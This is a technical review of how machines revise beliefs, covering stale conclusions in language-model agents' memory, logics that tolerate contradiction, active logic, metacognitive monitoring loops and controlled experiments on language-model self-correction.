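In one of his examples, an aptitude test indicates that a student called Karen has a talent for music but not for history. She did well in a history course, so she concludes that the course must have been easy. Days later she learns that the test results were wrong. If she no longer remembers that her opinion of the course came from the test, she will go on thinking the course was easy.

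Harman accepted this as reasonable for a person with a limited memory. But when a program that stores no reasons withdraws a premise, it can likewise keep the conclusions it drew from that premise. Harman's own rule also requires the link between a belief and its reasons, which he advises people not to store, because Karen can decide that her reasons were bad only if she knows what they were.

A designer can make a machine store all its reasons, whereas people cannot choose to remember all of theirs. For machines, the strength of the objection therefore depends on how much storage and computation the records require and how useful they are.

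### Old verdicts in an agent's memory

This question has come up again because language-model agents now work on tasks that last much longer than one conversation. Such an agent stores short records in long-term memory, and a search program retrieves a few relevant ones for each new request. Many of these records are conclusions whose premises can fail later.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks and publishes software. In one session, the agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library uses a model whose safety depends on a digital key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its record of the pass and publishes the library, which would now fail the check. The record was true when the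 agent wrote it, and the user did not mention the library when reporting that the key was revoked.

Their system, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions of other objects that the verdict depends on. A language model fills in this field when the agent records that an object passed. Before the next request, an ordinary program follows these dependencies through the whole memory. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent checks the object again. The user has stated each dependency outright in the conversation, usually by pasting in a document, so the model only has to extract it. Wang and colleagues did not test dependencies that the model would have to infer.

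They compared Tether with other memories on 720 simulated requests, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna as the agent. The table covers objects that should have failed because something they depended on was faulty, except for the average number of checks, which covers all objects. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems.

| Memory | Failing objects the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
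| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, withdrawing every old verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether was about as safe as withdrawing every verdict, and it needed fewer checks because it kept unrelated verdicts. However, it also withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct. All of these involved an object with a newer version, which triggers a new check in Tether even if the old version is fine.

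Without links, the agent could rarely work out the connection itself. When it relied on an outdated verdict and its selected records did not mention the failure, it published 645 of 657 failing objects. When the selected records did include the failure, it still published 199 of 318.

These results weaken Harman's objection as it applies to machines. The links made up only 11% of Tether's stored data, and following them took less than a thousandth of a second per request. But Harman was partly right about clutter. When Wang and colleagues showed the agent the records behind each verdict, instead of having a program follow the links, the agent read 55% more text and published 2.6% of the failing objects. So it seems better to store the reasons where a program can use them and keep them out of the agent's immediate view.

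Missing links quickly reduce the benefit. When users described dependencies in a different session from the check, the model recorded fewer of them, and Tether's rate of unsafe publication rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on the order of the sessions. In the worst-performing condition, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects with a complete chain of links and 40 of 81 with a missing link.

### Where the dependencies come from

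Doyle's program received a reason with each conclusion, because the problem solver that drew the conclusion could report how it was derived. A language model's memory usually doesn't include such reasons. Recent systems supply them in different ways, which affects what their results show.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap by having annotators supply the dependencies. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which old record it replaces, and PACMI then follows the annotated links. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address is superseded, and a restaurant recommendation based on it may need checking. PACMI keeps the old records because the user may later ask where they used to live. A rival method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly.

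On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. But following the links may have contributed little to this lead. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Removing a separate step, which checks whether a question assumes something outdated, did much more harm, cutting accuracy from 99% to 83%. Each case had only six old memories, and the model received up to five records at once, so it usually had the new evidence even without following the links. The test therefore provides little evidence about larger memories.

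*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which uses a language model to infer which beliefs depend on others. For each possible link, StateGraph has the model check whether the later belief would still hold if the earlier one failed and all other evidence stayed the same. This test distinguishes a belief that depends on another from one that merely concerns the same subject. For example, an agent might plan a review for three o'clock on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. If the user then mentions a Friday flight, StateGraph withdraws the plan unless something else supports it.

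The test, StateChangeBench, has 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the beliefs it should withdraw and withdraws few others. StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for the researchers' own version of CUPMem, an existing system. Its lead was 6.9 points when the affected belief was one step from the change, and 26 points when it was three or more steps away. Without the question about whether a belief would survive, StateGraph's score fell to 65.9, and the share of beliefs it wrongly withdrew rose from 5.2% to 19%.

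StateGraph's search for possible dependencies still missed more than a third of the real ones. Wang and colleagues also ran no significance tests and did not record how many times they ran each system. The Tether, PACMI and StateGraph papers share a first author and several co-authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar results from three separate groups would be.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared plan. The method checks the agent's old memories only when the agent needs them. One model call looks for events during the absence that might undermine a memory, and another checks whether they do. The method then withholds the undermined memories. Because it infers what each memory depends on when the agent returns, it can include connections that nobody thought to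 record, but it has to search through everything that happened in the meantime.

Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE with three models. TRACE was 18 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the best of five other policies when updates undermined old memories without mentioning them, but it had no consistent advantage when updates explicitly replaced old facts. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem reached 81% accuracy and TRACE 59%, but CUPMem processed about four times as much text. TRACE's accuracy also fell from 73% to 43% as absences got longer.

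### Finding a stale memory and repairing it

TRACE withholds a stale memory, and Tether marks one as unsettled, but neither determines what should replace it. This hardly matters for Tether, because the agent can call a checking tool that is always right. In many other cases, the system has to derive the new value itself.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately. The researchers created 20 simulated people, each with a year of emails, meetings and other records. An assistant stored 48 facts about each person, such as a list of important contacts, which the person might define as people they had met at least a certain number of times in recent weeks. The researchers then changed or deleted a record, or changed a definition. A program calculated the correct value of each fact and identified the records it depended on, so neither annotators nor a language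 model had to judge the answers.

They describe the result with a simple formula. Let *m* be the share of changed facts that the memory fails to withdraw. Let *r* be the share that it gets right after withdrawing and deriving them again, and *a* the share of the others that are right anyway. The share of changed facts that are right is then

(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*.

If a memory detects every change, *m* is 0 and the result is *r*. If it detects none, *m* is 1 and the result is *a*. Perfect detection therefore raises the result by *r* − *a* compared with no detection.

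For facts that depended on a changed definition, a memory without detection was right 7.5% of the time. With nearly perfect detection and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, deriving the new values, it was right 6.7% of the time. Detection did not help because the model could not derive the values correctly. When an exact program derived them instead, the same detection raised accuracy from 61.8% to 100%.

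Xu and colleagues found similar trouble with all four open-weight models they tested. None correctly derived more than 25% of the changed facts of this kind. The models did much better when they wrote a program to calculate the value. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 92% right when it saw every relevant record, but this could take more than 44,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for one fact. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7% right with every record available, so it had the information it needed but lacked the ability to do the calculation.

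Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in recording reasons. They tested a memory that withdrew a fact only when its definition changed or when the records the model had cited for it changed. This missed 16.9% of the changed facts after records changed and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most of the misses involved new records. For example, an assistant that lists Ana, Ben and Chloé as its owner's important contacts can cite the owner's meetings with them. But the list also depends on the owner having had too few meetings with Dana to include her. A later meeting with Dana could change the list, but the assistant could not have cited a record of it in advance.

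The second list in each of Doyle's reasons can record such absences, but someone has to know which ones to include. The safest alternative Xu and colleagues tried was to withdraw a fact whenever anything changed in the calendar or inbox it came from. This missed almost no changes, but it also withdrew more than 99% of the facts that were still correct.

### What has to happen before a retraction

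All these programs need something to reveal that a belief has failed. Doyle's problem solver has to report a contradiction, and AGM begins with a new statement that the reasoner accepts. In the tests of agents' memories, the researchers supplied a notice, a new record or a check that revealed each change.

A working program therefore proves only that a machine can store its reasons, follow them in a reasonable time and withdraw beliefs that have lost their support. It gives no evidence about how often false beliefs lead to a visible conflict. A false belief stays IN until something challenges it, even if every part of the program works correctly.

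The model may also fail to record a notice. With gpt-6-luna, Tether had only 15 unsafe publications among 2,903 objects, but 11 of them followed notices that the user mentioned in passing while asking for something else. A smaller model failed to record 22% of such notices. Wang and colleagues also tested Tether on 24 real security warnings about software written in Go. When the user passed on a warning and asked the agent to check it, Tether prevented every unsafe downstream publication. But when the user mentioned only in passing that a range of versions was affected, the model left most of those versions marked as safe, and the agent published about two-thirds of them.

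## Programs that watch for signs of their own failure

A program can retract a belief only after something reveals that the belief may be false. A contradiction between two of its beliefs is one of the clearest signs, but a program that reasons in classical logic cannot safely use it. In that logic a contradiction implies every other statement, a result that logicians call explosion. Suppose an assistant has stored one report that a shop is open and another that it is not. The derivation takes three lines:

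1. The shop is open, and the shop is not open.
2. The shop is open, or the rent is paid. (This follows from "the shop is open", because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. The rent is paid. (Line 1 also says that the shop is not open, which leaves only the other half of line 2.)

The assistant could prove in the same way that the rent is not paid. A small mistake about opening hours could therefore spoil decisions unrelated to shops, so a program has to be able to keep working after a contradiction before it can use one as a warning.

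### Logics that contain the damage

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that answer questions from conflicting reports. A statement counts as true if some source has reported it true, and as false if some source has reported it false. This gives four possible values, because a statement can also count as both or as neither. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2024) sets out how the values combine:

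- "Not A" counts as true if A counts as false, and as false if A counts as true.
- "A and B" counts as true if both parts do, and as false if either part counts as false.
- "A or B" counts as true if either part does, and as false if both parts count as false.

In the example, "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" are each both true and false. Suppose the only report about the rent is that nobody has paid it. "The shop is open, or the rent is paid" still counts as true because its first half does. Line 3 therefore goes from two statements that count as true to one that counts only as false. Belnap's logic does not allow the step because of this failure, which the philosopher David Lewis describes in *Logic For Equivocators*.

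The drawback is that people use the same step all the time. If a key is in the drawer or on the hook, and it is not in the drawer, we conclude that it is on the hook. Belnap's logic does not allow this as a general rule, because "the key is in the drawer" might be both true and false. A program can still draw that conclusion if it checks that every report about the drawer was negative.

Four truth values are also too few when computers report to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives a report from one computer that a sentence is only true and a report from another that it is both true and false. The server needs 16 (2^4) values to record every possible combination of the four. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) adds a value to separate what a computer does not know yet from what it can never know.

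The computer scientist Carl Hewitt thought that large systems never become consistent. *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic Reasoning* (Hewitt, 2011) uses "inconsistency robustness" to mean how well an information system performs while it constantly contains inconsistencies. In a large software system, different groups maintain the code, the documentation and the descriptions of how people use it. When they negotiate a change to remove one conflict, they usually create others. Hewitt concludes that no belief revision could make such a system consistent. He does not expect probabilities to solve this either, because different ways of calculating the same probability can give results near 0% and near 100%.

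Hewitt's Direct Logic keeps the reasoning about the drawer and the hook but drops general proof by contradiction, which proves a statement by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity. It allows the step to line 3, so it must block the explosion earlier, by limiting when a reasoner may add an unrelated alternative such as "or the rent is paid".

Hewitt also cites a list of ways developers can handle an inconsistency they have found. They can ignore it if the risk is low, postpone the repair and mark the affected parts, change the rule that flagged it, or improve the description without resolving every conflict. One of his examples of successful work despite inconsistency is physics, where general relativity and quantum mechanics have conflicted for decades. But physicists know about that conflict and use judgement to work around it, which a logic alone cannot do.

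### Active logic, one step at a time

Belnap's logic limits the damage from a contradiction but does not address its cause. Active logic, which Perlis and his colleagues developed from the late 1980s, treats a contradiction as an event that the program should respond to. Each inference takes one time step, and the program believes a conclusion only after drawing it. If it believes A and "if A then B" at step 5, it believes B at step 6.

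Most beliefs carry over from one step to the next, with two important exceptions. The program's belief about the time changes at every step. And if the program believes both P and "not P" at some step, Goldberg and Perlis explain in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, it keeps neither at the next step and records the conflict.

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, describe an agent waiting at a restaurant for A, who is due at noon. Each step takes a minute in this example, though a real system would be much faster. Under one rule, the agent asserts whatever it expects once the expected time has come.

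| Time | What the agent newly believes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | I do not see A. I expect to see A at 12:00. | It is looking for A, and has an appointment |
| 12:00 | It is now 12:00. | The clock has moved on |
| 12:01 | I should assert that I see A. | The expected time came at the previous step |
| 12:02 | I see A. | It has carried out the assertion |
| 12:03 | At 12:02 I believed both that I saw A and that I did not. | It has noticed the contradiction and dropped both beliefs |

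The designers make the agent form a false belief at 12:02 so that a failed expectation becomes a contradiction, which the agent can recognise with a very simple rule. It then finds "missed appointment" in a list of problems and picks the first suggested response, which is to phone A.

Dropping both beliefs also helps prevent an explosion. If "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" arrive together, the program may derive "the shop is open, or the rent is paid" at the next step. By then it has dropped "the shop is not open", so it cannot reach line 3. This protection is incomplete, because a program that already believed the shop was open may have derived the "or" statement earlier, and could then reach line 3 in the same step in which it notices the conflict. The program must therefore also avoid drawing pointless "or" conclusions.

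The conflict rule detects only direct contradictions between a statement and its denial. In the public holiday example, the program believes that today is a holiday, that the shop is closed on holidays, and that the shop is not closed. It detects no conflict until it derives "the shop is closed" one step later. Anderson and Perlis accept that this makes detection "hit-or-miss", because no program can find every hidden inconsistency in a language as expressive as theirs. They expect a conflict that matters to lead eventually to a direct contradiction. That may be too late if the program has already acted on the false belief.

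A program that suspends two contradictory beliefs can arrive at them again if it keeps the rules that produced them. In one of Goldberg and Perlis's examples, a program believes that all molluscs have shells, that cephalopods are molluscs, and that cephalopods have no shells. It then observes that an animal called Steve is a cephalopod. By step 3 it has concluded both that Steve has a shell and that he does not, so it suspends both beliefs. But it keeps the rules, and by step 5 it holds both beliefs again.

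Further rules make the repair. The program changes "all molluscs have shells" to "molluscs have shells unless they are known to be abnormal". At step 8 it restores the belief that Steve has no shell, because that conclusion came from the narrower category. The program makes such repairs as part of the same reasoning, whereas truth maintenance systems leave them to a separate process. A designer must still give the program the principle that narrower categories take priority. The program also treats the observation of Steve as certain, so it could not discover that Steve was really a snail.

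### Note, assess, guide

Many failures begin without any conflict between stored sentences. Anderson and Perlis mention a robot in a driving contest that tried to drive through a fence it could not see. They also mention a satellite whose controllers told it to turn away from Earth without telling it to turn back, which left its antenna unable to receive commands. A simple expectation would have revealed the problem in both cases, since the robot should have been moving forward and the satellite should have been hearing from Earth.

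Their proposal, the metacognitive loop, is a separate module that watches a host program and has three stages. It notes a departure from what the host expects, assesses what may have caused it, and guides a response into place. It then watches the response too, and tries something else if the problem continues. The expectations can concern:

- **The result of an action:** the wheels are turning, so the robot should move.
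- **Timing:** a user should answer a question within a certain time.
- **Overall performance:** the average reward should stay near its usual level.
- **Normal operation:** a satellite should hear from Earth regularly.
- **Content:** the words in a command should be in the program's dictionary.

*The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, proposes that a small set of general responses is enough for almost any problem. The module can have the host try again, ask for help, check its data or equipment, or make small random changes. It can also start training, ignore the problem, give up on the task or shut the host down. Most of these responses do not require a correct diagnosis, so the loop can be useful even when it cannot locate the error.

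The later version of the module contains three linked networks of concepts, one each for signs of trouble, possible failures and possible responses. It uses the signs to estimate how likely each failure is, and then how likely each response is to work. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, explain that each response has a cost and that the module chooses the response with the highest expected utility.

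Suppose fixing a stuck robot is worth 10 points. Backing up loses 1 point and has a 60% chance of working, so its expected value is 6 − 1 = 5. Calling for help loses 5 points and has a 95% chance of working, so its expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The robot should therefore back up first. If that fails, the module lowers its estimate of the chance that backing up will work, say to 20%. Backing up again is then worth only 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot should call for help.

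It makes sense for a program to monitor itself partly because it is much smaller than the world. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) argue that nobody can list every change in the world that might matter, but designers know which measures of performance they care about. Changes that harm performance will show up in those measures, and the program can usually ignore the rest.

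They also give a condition for when the monitor is worth having. Let *D* be the number of real problems it detects and *V* the average value of responding to one. Let *F* be the number of false alarms and *I* the average harm each one does. Before we count the cost of running the monitor, it improves performance whenever

*DV* > *FI*.

Suppose detecting a real problem does 50 units of good and a false alarm does 5 units of harm. If the monitor detects 4 real problems and raises 30 false alarms, it does 200 units of good and 150 of harm. With 41 false alarms, it would do more harm than good.

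### A learner whose rewards change

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that learns by trial and error. The program moved around a grid of 64 squares, with a reward or penalty in each of two opposite corners, and learned which moves led to the most reward. It normally took the best move it knew 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards and let the program make 10,000 more. In the most extreme case, a reward of 10 became a penalty of 10, and the penalty in the other corner became a reward.

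They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and compared a standard learner with five that had monitors. The simplest monitor responded after the learner missed the expected reward three times in a row. The others also counted it as a surprise when a reward took three times as long as usual to reach, or when average reward fell well below its expected level. The scores below are average reward as a share of the best possible average, so 1 would be perfect.

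| Learner | Response after three surprises | Score over all moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | Forget everything and start again | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive monitor | Forget everything and start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Make 80% of moves at random for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Make 80% of moves at random, falling to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
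| Sophisticated monitor | Start again or explore more, depending on severity | 0.567 | – |

The best monitor improved on the standard learner by about 7% on average, but results varied widely between cases. The standard learner did worse after bigger changes, which is also when starting again helped most. When the rewards merely switched from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, however, the simple monitor made the learner discard knowledge that was still almost entirely right, and the learner did worse than it did with no monitor.

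More sensitive detection alone gained almost nothing. It sped up responses to big changes, but it also caused some learners to discard their knowledge three or four times in a single run. The sophisticated monitor did better, which Anderson and colleagues credit to its ability to match the response to the problem. But they also made it ignore some repeated signs and wait 2,000 moves after each response, so part of its advantage may instead come from raising fewer false alarms.

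The ranking also depends on how long the learner has to use what it learns. Steady exploration had the lowest score overall, because random moves earn little, but the highest reported score at the end. Anderson and colleagues expect it to come out ahead over a longer run. They do not report scores over the last 2,000 moves for the simple and sophisticated monitors, so we can't tell whether the best monitor overall was still ahead by then.

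Each monitor may also have suited the 22 test changes unusually well, because the researchers designed it to fix weaknesses in earlier monitors and tested it on those same changes. They report averages without any measure of how much the runs varied. The 2006 paper says the sophisticated monitor did at least as well as the standard learner in all cases, but Anderson and Perlis mention some under-performance after medium-sized changes.

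Anderson and colleagues considered a more preventive design, a learner that allows in advance for changes in the rewards. They argued that it would behave worse while the rewards stayed the same, and that someone would have to know beforehand what kinds of change to expect. They did not test this design, so the study compares monitoring with doing nothing special, not with a serious attempt at prevention.

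Unlike many deployed programs, the standard learner also never stopped learning, so it would eventually have adjusted to the new rewards anyway. A monitor might help a program with fixed behaviour much more. Anderson and colleagues make this point but do not measure the effect.

### Trains and tanks

The group also added the loop to a program that controls simulated trains by conversation. If a user of the original program said "Send the Boston train to New York", saw the wrong train move, and then said "No, send the Boston train to New York", the program sent the same train again. The new version treated the repeated command as a contradiction and a possible sign that it had picked the wrong train. It then tried another train in Boston, or asked for the train's name if there were no others there. It could also ask what an unknown word meant. When told that "Metro" was another name for the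 Metroliner, it carried out the original command.

If the user did not answer a question, the program asked again, then asked whether everything was all right, and finally stopped expecting an answer. These are sensible responses, and the case of the wrong train shows why a program should remember how it interpreted a command. But the published accounts describe individual conversations and give no success rate.

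Haidarian and colleagues describe another test, in the tank game Bolo. The computer player had no plan for dealing with hostile gun emplacements, called pillboxes, and lost its tank the first time it met one. This violated its main expectation, that its tank would survive. The monitor compared past successes with failures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It had no information about which actions would reduce a pillbox's armour, so it ranked the available actions by how likely each seemed to work and tried them in turn, eventually finding that shooting at the pillbox worked.

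This is the most impressive of the smaller tests because the player found a solution that nobody had given it. It had to lose a tank first, which matters little in a game, but a real robot might not get a second try. Haidarian and colleagues call their tests pilot studies, and a few programs from one research group are weak evidence for their view that a small set of general responses can handle nearly everything.

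### Learning when a model is likely to be wrong

A learner that collects rewards soon detects when something has changed, but a program that labels pictures usually gets no such feedback once it is in use. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review a method that uses labelled examples to learn rules for when such a program tends to be wrong. They call these error-detecting-and-correcting rules.

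Suppose a model labels cars by make and by country. A detecting rule might be "if the model labels a car both Toyota and American, the Toyota label is wrong". A correcting rule might replace that label with Dodge. People choose the conditions the method considers, such as a clash between labels or a disagreement with another model, and the method learns which of them predict errors.

The main result concerns precision, the share of the model's labels of a given kind that are right. Suppose the model labels 1,000 cars as Toyotas and is right about 800, so its precision is 80%. It also labels 100 of these cars as American, and 60 of those 100 are not Toyotas. If the program removes the Toyota label from all 100, 760 of the remaining 900 labels are right, and precision rises to 84.4%.

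Shakarian and colleagues prove that the change in precision is always

*K* × (error rate when the condition holds − overall error rate),

where *K* is the share of labels that meet the condition divided by the share that don't. Here that is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.044. Precision therefore improves exactly when the model is wrong more often under the condition than it is overall. The proof does not assume that errors are independent of each other or of the condition.

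This condition is easy to meet. If only 30 of the 100 labels had been wrong, removing all 100 would still have raised precision, to 81.1%, even though 70 of them were correct. Removing labels can never raise recall, the share of real Toyotas that the model labels as Toyotas, and it lowers recall whenever any of the removed labels were right.

Correcting errors is harder than detecting them. Suppose that of the 100 suspicious cars, 40 really are Toyotas, 30 are Dodges and 30 are Fords. The detecting rule is right 60% of the time, but Toyota is still the best single guess. If the program relabels all 100 as Dodges, it will be right about 30 of them instead of 40. To do better, it needs information that separates the Dodges from the Fords. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling lowers the new label's precision if that label would be right less often for these cars than it is where the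 model already uses it. In one of the earlier experiments they review, with five classes, correction did little to improve recall.

The formula can also mislead when the program is used in a new setting, because a condition that predicted errors in the training examples may not predict them there. Shakarian and colleagues expect conflicts between labels to be more dependable signs of error, since labeling one car as both a Toyota and a Dodge is a mistake in any setting.

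A weak detector can still be useful if the program does something better with flagged cases than deleting or replacing a label. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes a system that turns written problems into equations and passes suspicious cases to a stronger language model. Only 48.8% of the cases it flagged were real errors, but its final accuracy was 87.7%. A false alarm leads to one extra call to the stronger model and need not destroy a correct answer. Shakarian does not give the accuracy without the detector, so we cannot tell from these figures how much it helped. He adds that research has made much more progress on detecting errors than on deciding how much effort to spend on them.

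### Failures that a monitor does not notice

A monitor needs the right expectations, and in the metacognitive loop the designer supplies the first ones. Suppose the assistant from the key-cutting errand expects its owner to leave at 7:15 and arrive at 7:40. The owner does both but finds the shop locked. Neither expectation has failed, so the assistant would detect the problem only if it also expected the owner to get a new key.

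A program that learns or adjusts its expectations may come to treat its own failures as normal. If a learner has always gone to the smaller of two rewards, its low average reward will match its expectations exactly. A slow decline could also go unnoticed if the expected level fell along with the actual one.

The 2006 study includes a version of this problem. When a penalty became a reward, the learner rarely found out, because it had learned to avoid that corner. It was even less likely to notice when nothing else had changed, since its usual rewards kept arriving. The sophisticated monitor also tended to underestimate such changes, and made the learner explore a little more when it should have started again. Anderson and colleagues suggest making the learner visit neglected squares after a surprise, but that does not help with changes that go unnoticed.

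The monitor can also get stuck when its response to an anomaly fails and causes a new anomaly, whose response fails in turn. Anderson and Perlis deal with this by keeping the monitor simple and having it track time, so that it must give up, postpone the task or ask for help after a long period without progress. This catches a monitor that takes too long, but not one that quickly reaches the wrong diagnosis. Almost every other part of their system can learn, but the monitor stays fixed.

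A monitor may rely on the same false information as the program it watches. Suppose a phone's clock is an hour slow, and an assistant on the phone uses it to plan the owner's trips. The owner will arrive an hour late, but a monitor that checks for lateness by the same clock will record each trip as on time.

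## Controlled experiments on self-correction in language models

When a language model reviews its own answer, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. It may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers measure both effects by giving models problems with known solutions and comparing the models' answers before and after a review.

### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of its problems correctly. It then reviews every answer, spoiling each correct one with probability *f* and fixing each wrong one with probability *r*. Its new accuracy is

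*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The review adds (1 − *a*)*r* and removes *af*, so it raises accuracy only when

*r* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a review has a probability *f* = 0.03 of making a correct answer wrong and *r* = 0.2 of fixing a wrong one, so a fix is more than six times as likely. A model that starts with 60% of its answers right rises to 0.582 + 0.08 = 0.662. A model that starts at 90% falls to 0.873 + 0.02 = 0.893, because it has nine correct answers for every wrong one. Reviewing stops helping once starting accuracy reaches *r* / (*r* + *f*), or about 87%.

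This is a problem for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question at length before answering. These models already get most questions right on many tests. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when most initial answers are right, even a small rate of changing right answers to wrong ones can cancel a much larger rate of correcting wrong ones.

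Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to fix. In the tests on school maths problems, Li classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as slips in calculation, but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest were mostly mistakes in setting up the problem or in logic, which a model is less likely to fix by checking its arithmetic. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If that is right, *r* falls as *a* rises, and self-review becomes less useful because errors are both fewer and harder to fix. This is still a guess, however, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors.

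Repeating the review does not solve the problem. If *r* and *f* stayed the same in every round, accuracy in our example would move towards 87% from above or below, closing 23% of the remaining gap each time. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes work by Liu and Meng that models repeated revision in this way, with the same two rates. In practice, the rates can change between rounds. Li found that DeepSeek gained almost nothing after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept improving through the third.

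*AhaPro* (2026) measures how often newer models correct or spoil their first answers, using Chinese puzzles in which pictures stand for a phrase. It compares the answer a model first favoured in its reasoning with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and spoiled 6 of 101 correct ones, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. But only half of its first answers were right. At the same rates, a model that got 90% right at first would lose about three points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong first answers (excluding one near-match) and had no net gain.

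In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models' attempts could even make their answers worse, as Song (2026) recounts in *Cross-Context Review*.

Outside feedback can greatly improve performance. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into logic programs, which a solver then ran. Running a program this way can expose errors that the model missed. Letting the models revise their programs raised average performance from 54.6% to 78.0%.

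### Detection, repair and false alarms

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) treats each of the two rates as the product of two probabilities. For *r*, these are the probability that a review flags a wrong answer and the probability that the model then repairs it. For *f*, they are the probability that the review flags a correct answer and the probability that the model then makes it wrong.

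If a review flags half of the wrong answers and the model repairs 40% of those, 20% of the wrong answers are corrected (*r* = 0.2). If the review also flags 10% of the correct answers and the model breaks 30% of those, 3% of the correct answers become wrong (*f* = 0.03). Doubling the detection rate doubles *r* if the repair rate stays the same, but detecting an error doesn't help when the repair depends on a fact the model never learned.

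*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows that a detection rate can be misleading. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own work, it detected a larger share of errors than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not rise significantly. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a repair, and it produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

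The self-reviews did little damage, mainly because the model rarely acted on its mistaken rejections. Of the 18 correct answers it rejected, it repeated 15 and replaced 3 with wrong ones. If it had acted on all 18 rejections, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review. A model that acts on reviews more often might therefore get worse results with the same reviewer.

### The self-correction blind spot

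A model may miss its own mistakes because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025) designed *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish between these explanations.

Chat programs label text as coming from either the user or the model. Tsui placed the same errors in user messages and in the model's own replies. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model replied that the sum is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when Tsui wrote the error into the model's reply and let the model continue, it ended its turn without correcting anything.

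Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. A model with no blind spot would do equally well in both cases.

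The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to mistakes in long solutions. Researchers cannot write the start of a reply for most closed models, but Tsui could test a few, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the failure to the training data. In several datasets for models without reasoning training, the typical example contains no words that could mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in one dataset of reasoning models' output contains 170 such words. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

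These results concern only errors, so they are informative about *r* but not *f*. A model that reads "Wait" after a correct answer may change that answer too, and a designer would need to know how often this happens before adding the word to every reply.

Reasoning models have seen many corrections in training, so one would expect them to have a smaller blind spot, but few studies have tested this directly. The closest is *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which covers nine models, including some that reason at length. Relabelling a false claim from a model's own thoughts as outside text made the model more likely to flag it. In a maths test, Qwen-72B accepted a false claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from a user, a tool or stored memory.

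The paper offers an explanation similar to Tsui's, that training rewards models for responding to outside text and gives them little practice in challenging their own. When asked to check its reasoning, a model tends to work through the problem again without rejecting the false claim. But Qwen-72B is well behind current models, so the size of the blind spot in the strongest reasoning models is still uncertain.

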